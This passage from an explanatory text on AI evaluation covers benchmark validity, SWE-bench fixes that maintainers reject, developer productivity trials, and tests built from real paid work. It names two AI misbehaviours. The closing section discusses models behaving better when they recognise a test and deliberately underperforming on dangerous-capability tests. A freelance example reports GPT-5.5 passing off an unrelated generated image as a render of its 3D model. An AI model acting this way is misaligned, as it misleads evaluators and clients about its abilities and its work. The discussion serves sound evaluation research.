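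Some questions can also be answered without the full ability they are meant to test. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model can do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers. On a multiple-choice test, a model that can rule out two of the four options for each question because they sound implausible will get half the questions right on average by guessing, without knowing the subject.

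### What 445 benchmarks had in common

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". About 12 per cent took all their questions from easily available data, and another 27 per cent took some from it. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Most scored responses at least partly by whether they exactly matched a stored answer. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or gave the uncertainty when comparing models, and only about half came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

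A vague definition makes it easy to claim too much for a score. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Its designers wanted to measure knowledge, but others later described it as a measure of general intelligence. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. On these two subjects alone, a model that gets 90 per cent of the law questions and 50 per cent of the chemistry questions right scores 84 per cent overall, while one with 80 per cent in law and 90 per cent in chemistry scores 81 per cent. The first model ranks higher because the test has more law questions, which is no reason to consider it more intelligent.

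The review counts weaknesses in design but does not estimate how much they distorted the scores. Some weaknesses, such as the strict output formats that 21 per cent of the benchmarks required, lower scores. The reviewers' judgements were fairly rough, since when two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences.

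### Patches that pass the tests

Comparing a benchmark's results with the judgments of people who would use the work makes the size of the error easier to see. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software bugs in section 9, accepts any fix that passes its hidden tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that maintainers can merge into the project or send back.)

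The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and this time approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for how strict and inconsistent the maintainers were. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. The models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores.

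Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the program or did not properly solve the problem, so the tests had missed real faults as well as untidy code. Hidden tests can also reject good fixes, as section 9 explained, but METR found this for only one of the 27 bugs it checked. In this sample, the tests were much more often too lenient than too strict.

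The maintainers' decisions show that a score of 60 per cent did not mean a project could use 60 per cent of the fixes, but the models may still have been capable of writing acceptable ones. A human developer gets comments from a reviewer and tries again, while the models had one attempt. METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the problems, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

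### Working developers with and without AI

Even a good fix saves time only if a developer can describe the problem, check the result and correct it faster than they could write the code without AI. In one laboratory experiment, AI made developers 56 per cent faster at building a very basic web server. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that most software work is nothing like that task, and that the AI's training data probably contained many similar programs.

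In one trial, 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, in projects where they had worked for five years on average. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The trial tested the AI tools of early 2025 on experts who knew their code extremely well, so the result is weak evidence about beginners or newer tools. It does show that users' impressions of the time AI saves are a poor substitute for measuring it.

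METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten who had taken part before were now 18 per cent faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were 4 per cent faster. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the true benefit was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed had withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

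One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Leaving out even a few such tasks can distort the estimate of how much time AI saves. For example, a developer might have eight tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours without it and 2 hours with it. AI would cut the total for all ten from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64 per cent. If the developer submitted only the first eight, the trial would show no saving.

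### Where the extra code goes

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using AI tools with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and followed the tools' effect from the first lines of code to the finished product. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

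| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased.

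They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before, *X*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate that one is a poor substitute for the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage where both count equally, that means an output of

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling *X* raises *Y* to 1.21, and even an unlimited *X* raises it only to 1.26, because people still have to review and release the work.

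*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company was still merging 85 per cent of them. The median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces. However, the rise includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. The paper's more cautious estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

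The two studies are more consistent than the figures "30 per cent" and "double" make them look. A merged pull request comes fairly early in Demirer and colleagues' chain, where they also found large gains, and He and colleagues did not measure how much the new code achieved. Acceptance also no longer meant the same thing, because the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. METR's maintainers turned down many passing fixes, so this change is a reason to be careful with the doubling. However, the company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality.

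Low output can therefore reflect the model or the organisation around it. If a fix breaks another part of the program, the problem is the model's code. But if a good fix waits two weeks for a busy reviewer, a model that writes better code will not help much, although one that could be trusted to do the review might. A small rise in releases is therefore not evidence that a coding benchmark mismeasured the model's coding ability.

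To separate the two, researchers would have to change the model while keeping the organisation the same, or the reverse. He and colleagues used the release dates of three new models to try to isolate their effect, but people's use of AI was rising steeply at the same time. They found an equally large apparent effect in a month when no new model came out. Their other comparisons are hard to interpret for similar reasons. AI raised output by 44 per cent in newer collections of code and by an uncertain 12 per cent in older ones, which may be because models perform badly on old code or because the newer projects use more modern technology.

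### Tests made from paid work

A test made from real jobs can assess the model outside the organisation and still judge its work by a client's standards. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, favouring those with the highest total pay whose work is mostly digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides. For 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's, without being told which was which.

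In the first results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts judged its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. They may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, since OpenAI's models often used dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

The tasks were real but unusually tidy, because each prompt contained everything the model needed. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried prompts that were 42 per cent as long and left out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse with these, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Employees often get vague instructions too, but they can usually ask someone to clarify them.

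Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what a model's speed is worth once somebody has to check its work. Let *M* be the time the model takes, *R* the time an expert needs to review the result, *H* the time to do the task by hand, and *w* the share of tasks on which the model does better than the professional. If the expert redoes all the others, the average time per task is

M + R + (1 − w)H

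The work took 404 minutes by hand, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and review took 109. With *w* at 39 per cent, the total is about 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it this way was only 1.12 times as fast. This calculation understates the time saved, since many of the losing answers were still usable. But it also leaves out the harm from disastrous mistakes, and experts rated about 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic.

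In the same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test based on whole freelance projects. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In one, the client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone, delivered as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Three people judge by majority vote whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

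The best system at launch managed this for 2.5 per cent of projects, while the best score on GDPval at the time was 47.6 per cent. Both tests use real paid work, so either figure could have been described as "real-world performance". GDPval consists largely of self-contained office tasks, while the freelance projects include animation, architecture and audio, which require a system to operate specialised software.

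By mid-2026 the best score on the freelance projects had risen to 15.8 per cent, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026) reported 16.1 per cent in *Import AI 464* in July. Newer models have come out since. Part of the rise may come from better elicitation, because the testers had also improved the scaffold and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. They allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and the two other new models $50, since Fable 5 costs more to run.

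### The price of realism

Realistic tests take much longer to grade than multiple-choice tests, which a computer can mark in seconds. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine expert comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and each comparison took more than an hour. At that rate, grading each new model would take one person about a year.

Having another model do the marking would save money. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its pass rates for earlier models matched those of human markers. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 per cent of the freelance projects, compared with 6.3 per cent for human markers, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18.8 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent. But it put the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for ranking them.

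One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what such a judge can miss. The client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't made from the model. To notice this, the judge has to open the 3D file and look around, the kind of work that is still difficult for AI systems.

Human judges are noisy as well. On GDPval, two experts agreed 71 per cent of the time about whose work was better, and METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the fixes that their own projects had once accepted. But Scale Labs reports that evaluators of the freelance projects agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, perhaps because most of the AI work was plainly inadequate. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 20 of those projects and GPT-5.5 on 15, and with only 240 projects in total, that difference could easily be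 luck.

Realistic tests are also hard to repeat under the same conditions. METR could not rerun its trial properly because developers had changed how they worked, and reviewers' standards may change as they see more AI-written code. Using real jobs does not prevent contamination either. Patwardhan and colleagues published 220 of their tasks for others to use, so later models may have trained on them.

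It is also hard to tell why a project failed. The system may have misread the brief, been unable to use the software, lacked taste or run out of money. How long a job takes a person doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for a model. Models did worse on GDPval tasks that took people longer, but this was not true of the freelance projects. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

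Artificial tests are better for finding causes because a researcher can change one demand at a time. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare a benchmark score to knowing that a high jumper cleared 85 per cent of the bars without knowing how high the bars were. They rated benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on how much each demands of 18 abilities, such as memory and understanding other people, and used the results to estimate how much of each ability a model has. They then asked 410 employees which of these abilities matter in their work. A company can use the estimates and the survey together to decide which jobs to try a model on, but Prunty and colleagues say it still needs to run the trial.

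### When the model recognises the test

Evaluators also test how AI systems behave, for example whether a model will use a password it was not supposed to find. Artificial settings are a particular problem for these tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

Suppose evaluators run 1,000 such tests and see no misconduct. If the model considers in 960 of them that it may be in a test, only the other 40 show how it behaves when that thought does not come up. A model that misbehaved in 7 per cent of such situations would still show no misconduct in 40 runs about one time in 18. So the evaluators could not confidently rule out a rate of 7 per cent, even though 1,000 clean runs might lead them to expect a far lower one. Running more tests of the same kind would be an inefficient way to find out, since only one in 25 would add relevant evidence.

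A model that considers whether it is in a test may not be sure of it, and may not change its behaviour. It might also raise the possibility during ordinary work, so evaluators need to know how often it does so there. If the figure were 95 per cent, the tests would resemble normal use in this respect, and the results might carry over well. If it were 2 per cent, the tests would mostly show how the model behaves in a situation that users rarely create. The other 40 runs are uncertain too, because a model might suspect a test without writing this down.

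A model's recognizing that it is being tested matters less for tests of ability, since knowing that a question comes from an exam does not give the model the answer. But a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and the evaluators would then wrongly conclude that it lacks them.

By Bronfenbrenner's definition in section 1, a study is ecologically valid if the subjects experience the situation as the investigator assumes they do. An evaluator who builds a simulated office assumes that the model will treat it as a real one, which it may not. Banerjee and Duflo's team dealt with the same problem in Kolkata by sending staff to buy real vegetables from children who took them for ordinary customers. Evaluators can similarly study everyday conduct through records of real use. They have to rely on simulations for the most serious misconduct, because they cannot safely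 give a model a real opportunity to do great harm.
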